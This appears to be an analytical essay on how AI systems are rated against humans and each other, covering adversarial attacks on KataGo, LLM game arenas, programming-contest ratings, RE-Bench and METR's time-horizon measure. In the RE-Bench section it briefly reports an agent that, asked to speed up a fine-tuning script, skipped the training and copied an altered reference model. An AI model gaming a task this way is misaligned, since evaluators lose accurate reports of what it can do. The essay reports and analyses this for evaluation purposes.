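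The expert even won after giving the KataGo bot nine stones. Under the European rating system, a player who breaks even at nine stones is eight and a half ranks stronger than the opponent. Since gennan places the best programs only about one rank below perfect play, this would put the expert far above perfect play, which is impossible. One win does not establish a break-even handicap, but the conversion would fail even if the expert kept winning.

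### Three players in a circle

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats an amateur, and the amateur beats the adversary. If each player has a single rating, the ratings cannot place every winner above the player it beat.

Fitting ratings anyway shows how badly they fail. The 95.7 percent below is the measured score at 4,096 visits. The other two scores are assumptions, chosen to be plausible:

| Pairing | First player's score | Gap implied by that score | Score predicted by the best-fitting ratings |
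|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary against KataGo | 95.7% | +539 | 51% |
| KataGo against amateur | 99% | +798 | 54% |
| Amateur against adversary | 90% | +382 | 45% |

If each player had a single rating, the three rating gaps around the circle would sum to zero. Here they sum to 1,719 points. With equal numbers of games in each pairing, the Bradley-Terry model rates all three players within 34 points of each other, so it predicts three close contests when all three are lopsided. More games would make the fitted ratings more precise but wouldn't improve the predictions.

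Wang and colleagues use this cycle to tell an attack from ordinary progress. If the adversary also beat everyone KataGo beats, it would just be a stronger Go player. They also cite earlier work arguing that cycles in games like Go become rarer as skill increases, but KataGo is a counterexample, at least when someone searches for the cycle.

### Repairs and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08 percent of its self-play games began in the middle of a ring attack. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network using only 32 visits.

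Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired networks, for about half as long as its original training. It won 47 percent of 400 games against the same new network at 4,096 visits, and 17.5 percent of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still captured rings, in a slightly different way. The repair made attacks require more computation, and the team thinks that much more training of this kind might make them impractical.

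According to Morse, the developers have since patched the best-known version of the attack, and it played no reported part in Shin's match in July 2026. But the 2023 network was also safe from the best-known version until the adversary trained against that network, so I would not treat the patch as evidence that KataGo can withstand a new adversary. A test would require training a new adversary against the current network, with a stated budget, and reporting how many games it wins.

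### What the rating still describes

Arguably, KataGo's rating was never meant to cover such opponents, only to predict results against people who play normal Go, which it does. Enthusiasts and professionals used KataGo for three years after its release in 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited either weakness in that time. A player who wants to know how KataGo would do against a typical professional can mostly ignore the adversary.

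A program's rating against ordinary opponents can change without any change to the program, because the population of opponents changes. Suppose a KataGo bot scores 99 percent against players rated 2500 who don't know the ring attack, and 10 percent against equally rated players who do. Its performance rating is 3298 if none of its opponents know the attack, 2884 if one in ten do, and 2531 if half do.

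Publishing an attack changes the population of opponents a program faces, and so does prize money, which gives people a reason to look for weaknesses. A rating from casual games is therefore a doubtful predictor of how the program will do in a match where the human can study it beforehand, as Shin did. The rating is an even worse guide to the program's worst case, which is better measured by its score against the best attacker anyone has trained.

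### Language models rated against each other

The problem is simpler in recent rankings of language models in games, where the models play only each other, so their ratings have no connection to human ratings.

In *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in ten strategy board games, including Splendor, Azul and Ark Nova. They combined the models with different software for running them to make 12 competitors, which played 480 three-player matches. They then turned each match into pairwise results, fitted the Bradley-Terry model to these results and set the group's average rating at 1500.

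A competitor rated 1700 on this list is 200 points better than the average of these 12 competitors. If all 12 improved by 300 points, no rating would change. If a thirteenth competitor joined and was 600 points below that average, the other 12 would each gain 46 points without playing any better.

*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar ranking for Game Arena, a platform run by Google DeepMind and Kaggle. The ranking combines ten games, including chess, poker and a word game, and weights them equally. A single release sets the weakest model at zero. When new models arrive later, the ranking can instead hold fixed the average rating of a set of unchanged older models, so that the newcomers do not shift the scale. Ratings from 2026 can then be compared with later ones, but neither can be compared with human ratings, even though chess has plenty of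 rated humans, because the fixed points are all models.

A player that competes against both language models and rated people could link the two populations. One candidate is ISMCTS, a conventional search program that Zhang and colleagues tested against the language models. It outranked 44.6 percent of its opponents on average, close to the middle of the group, but it would still need to play rated people. Each game would also need its own link, since ISMCTS outranked 83 percent of its opponents in Brass: Birmingham and none in Wingspan, though it played only six matches of each.

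Rating Go programs and people on one scale would also take more than one player who has faced both. If KataGo were the only link between Wang's adversary and people, the adversary's 95.7 percent score against KataGo would put its rating 539 points above KataGo's, and therefore far above every human professional's. A few games against amateurs would show that this rating is too high.

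## Programming contests: placing a model on the human rating scale

Programming contests can be used to compare language models with people, because thousands of rated contestants work on the same problems. Contestants write programs, a server tests them automatically, and the site ranks everyone by score. A model can attempt the same problems later, and its score shows where it would have finished.

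Contest rules limit hours and submissions but not computing power. In an afternoon, a person can write a few programs, while a model can write a thousand and submit the best ten. This can raise the model's rating by hundreds of points.

### From a finishing place to a rating

The contest site Codeforces treats a contest as a set of games between every pair of contestants, each won by whoever finishes higher. The Elo formula gives the probability that someone rated r finishes behind each of the others, and the sum of these probabilities is the expected number of people who finish ahead. A contestant's performance is the rating r at which this expected number equals the number who actually finished ahead.

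Suppose 200 contestants are rated 2000, 300 are rated 1600 and 500 are rated 1200. A model that finishes behind 100 of them performs at about 2075. If it solves the same problems faster and finishes behind only 60, it performs at about 2195. Codeforces gives more points for quick solutions, so anyone who simulates a contest has to assume a speed for the model, and that assumption affects the model's rating.

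Codeforces keeps a running rating for each person and moves it halfway towards their latest performance after each contest, as Quan, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *CodeElo*. For models, *CodeElo* instead averages the performances from 54 contests. This reduces the standard deviation from 300 to 500 points, which is typical for a single contest, to about 50. A running rating would be far less precise. If a single performance has a standard deviation of 400 points, the running rating would have one of about 230, although *CodeElo* says it would vary as much as a single performance.

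AtCoder, a Japanese site, also converts each finishing place into a performance score, usually between 0 and 3500. It then combines a person's scores into a rating that rewards high scores and hardly penalises low ones, because it wants people to take risks and to enter even when they don't expect to do well. This suits people who choose their contests, but it overstates the skill of a model that is very good at a few problems and mediocre at the rest.

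### Four ways to enter a contest afterwards

The published methods differ in nearly every rule that matters:

| Test | Submissions per problem | Treatment of time | Problems | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test of o3 | 10, chosen from 1,162 drafts | Median score of people who solved the problem | 12 Codeforces contests, December 2023 to August 2024 | 2724 |
| CodeElo | 8 | Every answer assumed to arrive in the first minute | 54 Codeforces contests, May to November 2024 | o1-mini: 1578 |
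| LiveCodeBench Pro | 1 | Not scored | 584 problems, collected as contests ran | o4-mini-high: 2116 |
| ALE-Bench | 1, after unlimited test runs | Four hours per problem | 40 past AtCoder contests | o4-mini-high: 2104 (AtCoder scale) |

The most elaborate simulation is in OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). For each problem, an early version of the model o3 wrote 1,162 programs, and a learned scoring function ranked them. OpenAI then submitted up to ten of them and counted the problem as solved if any passed all the tests. For each solved problem, o3 received the median score of the people who had solved it after the same number of failed attempts. Its total score gave it a place in each contest, and 2724 is the rating that best fits those places. OpenAI notes that with enough machines o3 would have answered faster than people, so using its real times would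 have raised the rating.

Quan and colleagues' bot submitted each model's programs to Codeforces, so the official tests judged them. Failed attempts lowered a model's score, as they do for people, but time taken did not. The researchers left out the hardest division because most models could solve almost none of its problems. Ratings depended heavily on the choice of contests. Under identical rules, o1-mini's rating averaged 1906 in contests meant for people rated up to 1600, and 1197 in the harder contests open to everyone.

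*LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) rated models by which problems they solved instead of by their finishing places. Codeforces rates problems as well as contestants, so that a contestant rated 2400 has an even chance of solving a problem rated 2400 during the contest. Starting from the assumption that ratings follow a normal curve, the team found the rating that best explained each model's results. The models had one attempt at each problem and could not run their code.

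This method is only partly neutral on speed, although Zheng and colleagues call it neutral and put the benefit of assuming "infinite typing speed" at 200 to 300 points. A problem's rating comes from people who had to divide a fixed contest time among all the problems, and some of them failed because they ran out of time, whereas the model has no such limit.

*ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) used a different kind of contest. In AtCoder's heuristic contests, everyone works on one optimisation problem with no known perfect answer, such as planning delivery routes. Each model spent four hours writing a program and improving it based on its scores on test cases. The final program's score determined the model's place on the original leaderboard. The rules allowed unlimited computing power for development.

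o4-mini-high earned a rating of 2104 under AtCoder's formula, which would put it in the top 12 percent of human contestants, but its average performance was 1520, in the top 22 percent. The average rating for human contestants is about 150 points above their average performance, while the gap for this model was 584. It performed at 1600 or better on 32.5 percent of problems, whereas people with similar ratings do so on 56 percent. Imajuku and colleagues therefore recommend judging AI systems by average performance rather than rating.

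All four methods use past problems, which a model might have seen in training. OpenAI chose contests held after o3's training data ended and searched for copies of the problems. Imajuku and colleagues found no noticeable change in performance at the models' training cut-off dates. Memorised answers are therefore probably a smaller problem here than the rules on attempts.

### One model, three ratings

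OpenAI's results make it possible to rate o3 again under different rules. For each of 102 problems, the paper lists the difficulty rating and how many of the 1,162 programs were correct. The table below uses Codeforces' problem ratings, as Zheng and colleagues do but without their starting assumption, and finds the rating at which a contestant would be expected to solve the same number of problems:

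| Rule | Problems solved, out of 102 | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| One program per problem | 45.6 on average | 2110 |
| Ten programs, picked at random | 61.8 on average | 2530 |
| Ten programs, picked by ranking all 1,162 | 73 | 2830 |

The model is o3 in every row, but its rating rises by about 720 points from the first rule to the last. Under the Elo formula, a contestant with the last rating would finish ahead of one with the first in 98 percent of contests. The last rating is also about 100 points above OpenAI's figure of 2724, which depends on the problems and on the scores and ratings of the people in each contest.

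People can resubmit too, so allowing ten submissions is not unfair in itself. The 300 points gained in the last step are harder to compare with human performance, because they come from writing more than a thousand programs and discarding nearly all of them. On one problem rated 2300, only six of the 1,162 programs were correct. Ten random picks would have included a correct program about 5 percent of the time, but the ranking placed a correct program first.

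An earlier system, o1-ioi, improved in the same way. Its rating rose from 1807 to 2092 when OpenAI discarded programs that failed the sample tests, and to 2214 with a full selection strategy.

The number of attempts also explains much of the gap between two published ratings for o4-mini. OpenAI reported 2719, while Zheng and colleagues measured 2116 at the model's strongest setting. At the medium setting, allowing ten attempts instead of one raised the rating they measured from 1793 to 2334. They attribute most of the remaining 400 points to OpenAI's model being able to run and test its code, but this is a conjecture. If OpenAI also ranked many drafts, as it did for o3, that would explain part of the 400 points.

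### The live contests

Taking part live removes the doubts about old problems and simulated speed. It leaves the number of drafts uncontrolled.

| Contest | Length | Best AI result | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtCoder heuristic final, July 2025 | 10 hours, one problem | Second | First, by 9.5% |
| ICPC World Finals, September 2025 | 5 hours, 12 problems | 12 solved | 11 solved |
| AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058 | 4 hours, one problem | First | Second |
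| AtCoder algorithm final, 2026 | 7 hours, five problems | 8,300 points | 4,300 points |
| International Olympiad in Informatics, August 2026 | Two days | 535.4 out of 600 | 498.27 |

At the 2025 heuristic final, twelve people and an OpenAI model had to wait at least five minutes between submissions, according to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic*. This limited each contestant to about 120 submissions in ten hours, though they could also test programs privately. The Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak won. Both sides had identical hardware, according to Particle.news' *Human Programmer Edges Out OpenAI Model by 9.5% in AtCoder Finals*. This presumably refers to the machines that ran the finished programs, since a large language model needs far more computing power than a contestant's computer provides.

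The model finished behind one person and ahead of eleven. If the finalists were equally strong, this result puts its performance 417 rating points above theirs. But the estimate is based on a single problem, and a model's performance can easily change by hundreds of points from one problem to the next.

The ICPC is the main programming contest for university teams, with three students per team sharing one computer. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Google reasoning models achieve gold-level scores in ICPC coding contest* (2025) reports that 139 teams competed. Of OpenAI's models, GPT-5 solved eleven problems and an experimental model solved the last one on its ninth submission. They could run code but had no internet access, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2025). Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think took part remotely, started ten minutes late and solved ten problems. VentureBeat notes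 that neither company's system was formally in the competition.

ALE-Agent, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, was the first AI to win an AtCoder heuristic contest live. It finished ahead of 804 people and used $1,300 of computing power, spread over several companies' models. The contest lasted four hours, according to *AI defeats all programmers at international tournament* (Aliyeva, 2026).

OpenAI then won the 2026 algorithm final by a wide margin. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* describes the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6, with a small program around it that scaled up computing during the contest. It had no internet access. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* sets a five-minute penalty for each wrong attempt, but penalties only break ties between contestants with equal points, so a system that is far ahead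 on points can make wrong guesses without losing its rank.

About a month later, a specially trained version of the open model Nemotron outscored every contestant at the Olympiad for school students. Ginsburg (2026) reports in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* that the model had the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants. Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026) puts the number of contestants at nearly 400.

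These wins are also beyond what the human scale can measure, because no finite rating makes the expected number of people ahead of a model equal to zero. Quan and colleagues' formula avoids this by using the model's place instead of the number ahead, so it treats a winner as if one person had done better. Their rating for a first place is therefore a convention, like a performance rating for a perfect chess score.

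### Why the length of the contest changes the ranking

In ALE-Bench, o4-mini-high averaged 1677 in short contests, which last about four hours, and 1307 in long ones, which last one to two weeks. People average about 1250 in both. Someone who performs at 1500 in both formats would be expected to lose to the model in 73 percent of short contests but beat it in 75 percent of long ones.

Imajuku and colleagues attribute the models' advantage in short contests to the number of attempts they make. In four hours, o4-mini-high wrote more than 100 programs and ALE-Agent about 1,000, while a person might explore a few approaches. Given two weeks, people find more sophisticated solutions that making many attempts does not produce by itself. Tests in which models wrote only one working program support this explanation, since o4-mini-high then scored only 58 points higher in short contests than in long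 ones, compared with 370 when it could make repeated attempts.

Part of the difference has a simpler explanation. The models stopped after four hours in both formats, while people had between 199 and 367 hours in the long contests, so the models used at most about 2 percent of the time available. The benchmark therefore does not show how a model would do if it worked for a full two-week contest.

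The live finals give mixed evidence on whether longer contests favour people. In 2025, OpenAI's model led early but lost its lead about midway through the ten hours, so a shorter contest might well have had a different winner. In the 2026 algorithm final, the extra time helped the AI. After two hours, the system had at most 3,300 points and had not solved problems D or E. It solved D after about three hours and E later, which brought it to 8,300. Long contests favour people only if the model runs out of useful things to try, and that depends on the model, the problem and the amount of computing power per hour.

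Contestants given the same clock time may also work for different lengths of time. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* describes a two-day contest, again with an OpenAI agent, in which nobody could submit between 22:00 and 08:00. The rule doesn't bar work during those hours, so an agent left running overnight gains up to ten hours of working time on a person who sleeps.

### Official rules or computing spend

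One view is that the official rules define the skill. Entrants are judged on the programs they produce within a set time and number of submissions, regardless of how they produce them. AtCoder doesn't penalise people for typing fast or having practised for ten years, so there is no obvious reason to penalise a model for discarding a thousand drafts. Anyone who needs a delivery plan by this afternoon likewise cares only about how good the plan is.

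The rules also limit models. At the 2024 Olympiad, o1-ioi generated 10,000 programs for each part of a problem but could submit only 50 per problem, and it scored 213 points. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions, the model scored 362, just above the gold-medal line.

The opposing view is that a model has no single rating until someone states how much computing power it used. A five-hour contest limits how much thinking a person can do, but a model can do more in the same time by working in parallel. Ginsburg's smaller model scored 291 points on the 2025 Olympiad problems after its training, and 468 once it could also generate, test and refine many solutions, which put it above the gold-medal cutoff of 438.

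On ten ALE-Bench problems, a version of ALE-Agent that developed one program at a time averaged 1264 and cost $11 per problem. A version that explored 30 at a time averaged 1879 and cost $100 per problem. Both versions used Gemini 2.5 Pro, but if two companies reported these scores without the costs, the second would seem to have a much better model.

The official rules are enough to settle who won, but a general claim about skill also has to account for the budget, because the same model could have finished far higher or lower with a different one. Reporting the spend takes one line, and Zheng and colleagues already print the average cost per problem beside each rating. Because prices fall quickly, the number of drafts and the amount of text generated would also be useful.

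Sakana AI's $1,300 is $325 an hour, which is more than most programmers earn but little for a company with a valuable routing problem. The Decoder's account of OpenAI's win in the 2026 algorithm final doesn't give the cost, so readers can't tell even roughly how much OpenAI spent for its 8,300 points.

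## RE-Bench: the same research tasks under equal time budgets

RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench) compares AI models with people under several time limits, whereas a programming contest compares them under only one because it has a single deadline. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, released the benchmark in November 2024.

METR researcher Neev Parikh describes its seven open-ended machine-learning tasks in an interview on a podcast, The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*:

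- Two are about speed. Contestants write fast low-level code for a graphics processor (GPU), or shorten the running time of a script that fine-tunes a language model.
- Three are about prediction error. Contestants repair a language model whose word table is scrambled, build one without basic operations such as division, or work out the best settings for a model larger than any they may train.
- Two are about better answers. Contestants train the small model GPT-2 to answer questions, or get GPT-3.5 to solve contest problems in the programming language Rust.

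Contestants start with working code and try to improve it. The starting code scores 0, and a reference solution that the task's author worked on for much longer than eight hours scores 1. A better solution scores above 1. On the GPU code task, OpenAI's o1-preview beat every other participant, human or AI.

METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) reports that 61 human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts, about ten per task. METR recruited them from its staff's professional networks, its job applicants and graduate programmes, and gave them tasks in their own areas. They could use the internet and language models. Their average score after eight hours was 0.64.

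### Splitting the budget into attempts

The AI agents of 2024 (models with software that let them run commands) made progress within minutes but then tended to repeat the same idea. METR therefore split an agent's time into short attempts, each from a clean start, and kept the best score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with half-hour attempts (16 in an eight-hour budget) and o1-preview with two-hour attempts (four in the same budget). Parikh says 16 fresh starts did far better than one eight-hour run.

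This method rewards an agent for being erratic. Suppose two invented agents make half-hour attempts whose scores follow the normal curve. The erratic one averages 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.20, and the steady one averages 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.05:

| Total budget | Attempts | Erratic agent's best score, on average | Steady agent's best score, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
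| 2 hours | 4 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 8 hours | 16 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| 32 hours | 64 | 0.67 | 0.42 |

Neither agent gets better at using time. The erratic one overtakes the other because its lucky attempts are better.

Parikh says that keeping the best attempt requires that the contestant can see how well each attempt did and that everything can be undone before the next one. RE-Bench mostly meets both conditions, since its tasks are self-contained and agents can check their own scores, but much real work does not. METR later left the task about a larger model's settings out of these comparisons because models often did well on it through lucky guesses, and more attempts gave them more guesses.

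Keeping the best attempt also makes a missed cheat more damaging. One agent, told to speed up the fine-tuning script, skipped the training and copied over an altered version of the reference model. If nobody notices, one such attempt out of 16 determines the agent's score.

METR applied the same method to people, but only for budgets longer than eight hours. It recorded each expert's score after two hours and after eight. For a 16-hour budget, it drew two experts' attempts at the same task and took the better one, and for 32 hours it took the best of four. It averaged the results of many such draws to get the human score.

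The human curve therefore shows people building on their own work only up to eight hours, the longest anyone worked. Beyond that, it shows how far the best of several experts exceeds the average expert. One person with 32 hours might do better than the best of four people with eight hours each, by learning from early mistakes, or worse, if the best of the four was more skilled.

### The crossover in 2024

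| Total budget per task | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts were narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours | The experts scored twice as high as the best agents |

A report by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, gives the ratios for two and 32 hours. A two-hour test would have shown the agents far ahead, and a 32-hour test the experts. Any single number for the difference would have been wrong at most time budgets, so the comparison needs a curve of score against time for each side.

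The four-to-one ratio is less impressive than it sounds, because a ratio of four between two low scores can be a small difference. The experts spent much of the first two hours reading and familiarizing themselves with the task, so they had barely improved on the starting code. METR had also asked them to do well at both two and eight hours, which it says may have hurt both results. People who knew they had to stop after two hours would probably have read less and tried something sooner.

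People kept improving between two and eight hours, while the agents gained more slowly. But all of the human gain after eight hours comes from choosing between attempts by different people, so the human lead at 32 hours is not evidence that an expert makes good use of a second, third and fourth working day.

RE-Bench scores are not ratings, because early improvements are much easier than later ones. Going from 0.2 to 0.4 takes less skill than going from 0.8 to 1. Percentiles can be roughly converted to Elo differences. With eight hours, the agents placed between the 10th and 40th percentiles of the experts. If an agent's percentile is its win rate against these experts, an agent at the 40th percentile is about 70 Elo points below an even match with them, and one at the 10th is about 380 points below. Parikh thinks that a group with more of the world's best engineers would have lowered the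 agents' percentiles.

Another option is to compare the time each side needs to reach the same score, which works like a break-even handicap. Parikh puts the best agents at about 0.6 with the largest budget, 64 hours, just below the experts' average after eight hours. At that level, an expert could give an agent eight times as much time and still be slightly ahead. At two hours, the agent could give the expert extra time instead. The same measure can compare two models. METR found that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed 16 hours to do roughly as well as OpenAI's o1 did in one.

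### Is an hour the same for both sides?

METR held time equal because it was simple. Parikh says that with a dollar budget, one would want to vary spending on GPUs and labour separately, which is harder to arrange when collecting attempts from dozens of paid experts. METR also plotted the results against cost, excluding GPUs.

An average eight-hour agent run used 29 million tokens (word fragments) of input and half a million of output and cost $123, The Cognitive Revolution reports. An expert's eight hours cost about 15 times as much, or roughly $1,850. The table below adds GPUs at the interviewer's price of $2 an hour each. The most demanding tasks need six GPUs, and one task needs none.

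| What both sides have equal amounts of | Agent hours for every eight expert hours |
|---|---|
| Clock time | 8 |
| Money, on a task without GPUs | 120 |
| Money, on a task with two GPUs | 97 |
| Money, on a task with six GPUs | 71 |

The best agents scored about 0.6 with 64 hours, and more time would have raised that slightly. So the experts' narrow lead at eight hours becomes roughly a tie at equal cost.

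The experts' lead at 32 hours would probably survive a comparison at equal cost. On a task without GPUs, four experts cost as much as about 480 agent hours, 15 times the agents' original budget. The agents' scores rose from at most about 0.2 with half an hour to about 0.6 with 64 hours, so each doubling of the budget added less than 0.1 on average. A budget 15 times as large is just under four doublings and would add less than 0.4. The agents needed to gain more than 0.5 to catch the experts, which would have meant doubling their score. This estimate extrapolates well beyond the data, though, and the agents' scores may level off.

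METR notes that RE-Bench scores are also sensitive to how quickly the hosting company runs the model. On faster machines, the same model can read and write more within the time limit, so it can score higher.

Running copies of an agent also shortens the wait for a result. METR counts total hours, but half-hour attempts can all run at once, so 128 copies can use a 64-hour budget in half an hour. On a task where each attempt uses six GPUs, this would occupy 768 GPUs and cost about $1,750, slightly less than one expert's working day. Experts can also work in parallel, but in these data their scores take at least two hours, and their better scores at least eight.

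The best argument for equal clock time is that both sides get the same GPUs for the same number of hours. Parikh points out that an agent with 64 hours uses far more GPU time than an expert with eight. Equal time is a sensible condition for a laboratory short of GPUs. Equal cost better reflects the choice facing a laboratory with plenty of GPUs but few engineers, and I think it is the better default for testing claims that agents can replace paid work. Publishing scores at several budgets, with the token and GPU costs of each, would let readers make either comparison.

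### What has happened since

METR reuses RE-Bench tasks in its time-horizon measure, which rates a model by the length of task it can complete. This measure counts each attempt as either a success or a failure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets the success threshold for each RE-Bench task at the average score of human attempts lasting seven to nine hours.

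In a note of March 2026, METR compares two of Anthropic's models on the five tasks still in use. Claude Opus 4.5 already succeeded every time on one of them. On the other four, the success rates were:

| Task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Train GPT-2 to answer questions | 0% | 100% |
| Get GPT-3.5 to solve Rust problems | 25% | 100% |
| Predict the best settings for a larger model | 25% | 86% |
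| Repair the scrambled model | 50% | 100% |

All five tasks are public, so the answers could have leaked into the training data. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR found no sign in simple checks that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. The model also does well on other optimisation tasks, so its results are more likely to reflect real skill than memorisation.

The longer record shows how quickly this happened. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, a page built from METR's public run logs, gives these overall success rates:

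| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (newer version) | 9% |
| o3 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% |

The 62 percent for Opus 4.5 is well above the 40 percent average across METR's five tasks, so the logs probably cover a different set of tasks or runs. Progress was uneven between companies, with OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at only 25 percent.

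These rates can't be added directly to the 2024 curves because they count single attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 9 percent looks much worse than its 2024 results, when it could keep the best of 16 attempts. If it had a 9 percent chance on every task, it would have a 78 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. If all its successes came from one task in seven, 16 attempts would solve only that task, for an average of 14 percent. The single-attempt rate is 9 percent in both cases, so converting it to a best-of-16 result requires the rate for each task.

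Opus 4.6's 97 percent is how often it reached a fixed score, so it can't be converted into a rating as if it were a result against a human opponent, where 97 percent would mean a lead of about 600 Elo points. Experts' scores vary widely, and a model that always landed just above their average would pass every time and still lose to many of them. The result shows that Opus 4.6 reliably reaches the average expert's eight-hour level, so the experts' narrow lead of 2024 is gone, but not how far above that level the model is or whether it would beat the best of four experts.

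METR has kept using the same 71 attempts made by human experts in 2024 while the models changed, so a rise in a model's success rate on a given task can't come from weaker human opponents. But the experts had help from the language models of 2024, so their scores reflect work done with assistants that are now badly out of date.

If researchers repeated the human attempts under the same rules, an expert with Opus 4.6 as an assistant could submit whatever it produced and score about as well as the model alone. The contest would then measure what a person adds to the model rather than compare the two. Banning AI help would restore the comparison, but it would test engineers under conditions in which few of them now work. Researchers would have to state which assistants they allowed when reporting a new human baseline.

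## METR's time horizon: human working time as the scale

RE-Bench gives people and AI agents the same number of hours and compares their scores. METR's time horizon instead uses human working time to measure how hard a task is. A task that takes people two hours counts as a two-hour task, however long the AI spends on it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve predicts that the model has a 50 percent chance of success.

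Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in 2025 with about 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking out a shell script from four file names takes people 3 seconds, looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, and speeding up a trading simulation with custom GPU code takes 8 hours. On this scale, GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, released in 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. Between those releases, horizons doubled about every seven months.

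According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model works for two hours.

### Tasks as rated opponents

For a model with horizon h attempting a task that takes people time t, the chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log h − log t)))

Here log is the natural logarithm, and the slope b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success are therefore (h/t)^b to 1. This is the Bradley-Terry model, with h^b as the AI model's strength and t^b as the task's. On the Elo scale, the AI model's rating lead over the task is 400 × b × log10(h/t).

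Each task is thus like an opponent that the model either beats or loses to. A chess player's rating comes from the results of games, and in item response theory, the statistics behind many exams, a question's difficulty comes from who answers it correctly. METR instead rates a task only by how long it takes humans. A model's horizon therefore depends only on its own results and doesn't change when other models are added.

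Take a model with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 0.8:

| Human time for the task | Model's rating lead | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | +289 | 84% |
| 30 minutes | +193 | 75% |
| 1 hour | +96 | 64% |
| 2 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 4 hours | −96 | 36% |
| 8 hours | −193 | 25% |

Some work requires more than 50 percent reliability, so METR also publishes an 80 percent horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/b). An 80 percent score corresponds to a lead of 241 points. At 96 points per doubling, the 80 percent horizon is 2.5 doublings below the 50 percent horizon of two hours, or about 21 minutes. If the slope b is 0.6, a doubling is only 72 points and the 80 percent horizon drops to 12 minutes.

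METR fits a separate slope for each model, so the tasks have no single set of ratings. The gap between a one-hour and an eight-hour task is about 300 points for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but only 210 for Claude Opus 4.5. If all models shared one slope, each task would have a single rating, as in an ordinary rating list. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a shared slope also predicts unseen results better on 11 of their 12 measures. METR reached the same conclusion in its tests in March 2026.

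Fitting a separate slope for each model can shorten a model's horizon when it does better. When METR took Claude Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes to a success, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, which raises the predicted success rate on long tasks. Without those failures, the curve falls more steeply and the horizon is shorter. A chess rating, by contrast, can't drop because a player won more games. With a slope shared across models, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is about 8 hours 20 minutes.

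The 50 percent success rate is also an average over different tasks. GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take humans 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. Giving it 16 attempts per task would help mainly on the tasks with mixed results.

### Where the human times come from

Most of the human times come from contractors with an average of about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The majority had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same computing environment as the agents and earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. METR's staff did the tasks that take less than a minute.

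People succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues excluded the failed attempts when calculating task times because many seemed irrelevant to AI. Some people lacked the right expertise, and others gave up for no clear reason. The pay scheme encouraged giving up, since a contractor could earn more by guessing quickly and moving on to another task.

But leaving out failures makes hard tasks look shorter. Suppose three people would need 2, 4 and 16 hours for a task, but each has only eight. The third fails, and the geometric mean of the two successful times is 2.8 hours, whereas the geometric mean of all three would have been 5.

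Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because one very slow person affects it less and because it predicts AI performance better than the ordinary average. The ordinary average would make task length estimates about 25 percent longer, according to a later METR note by one of the paper's lead authors.

Other tasks have no measured time. In the original paper, researchers estimated the length of 21 of 169 tasks. METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January 2026 and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29 percent of the 228 tasks in the new suite have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. Long tasks are more likely to have estimated times, as Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The long tasks also largely determine the horizons of the best models.

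### From 12 hours to 7

METR compared repeated human attempts at the same task to see how much the times vary. About 80 percent of single times fall within a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80 percent of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. At a slope of 0.8, a threefold error misplaces a task by 153 rating points. Averaging four successful attempts reduces the factor of three to about 1.7.

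The tasks with the longest recorded times probably include some whose times came out too high by chance, which inflates the horizons of the models that solve them. METR's rough correction lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 36 percent, to 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60 percent.

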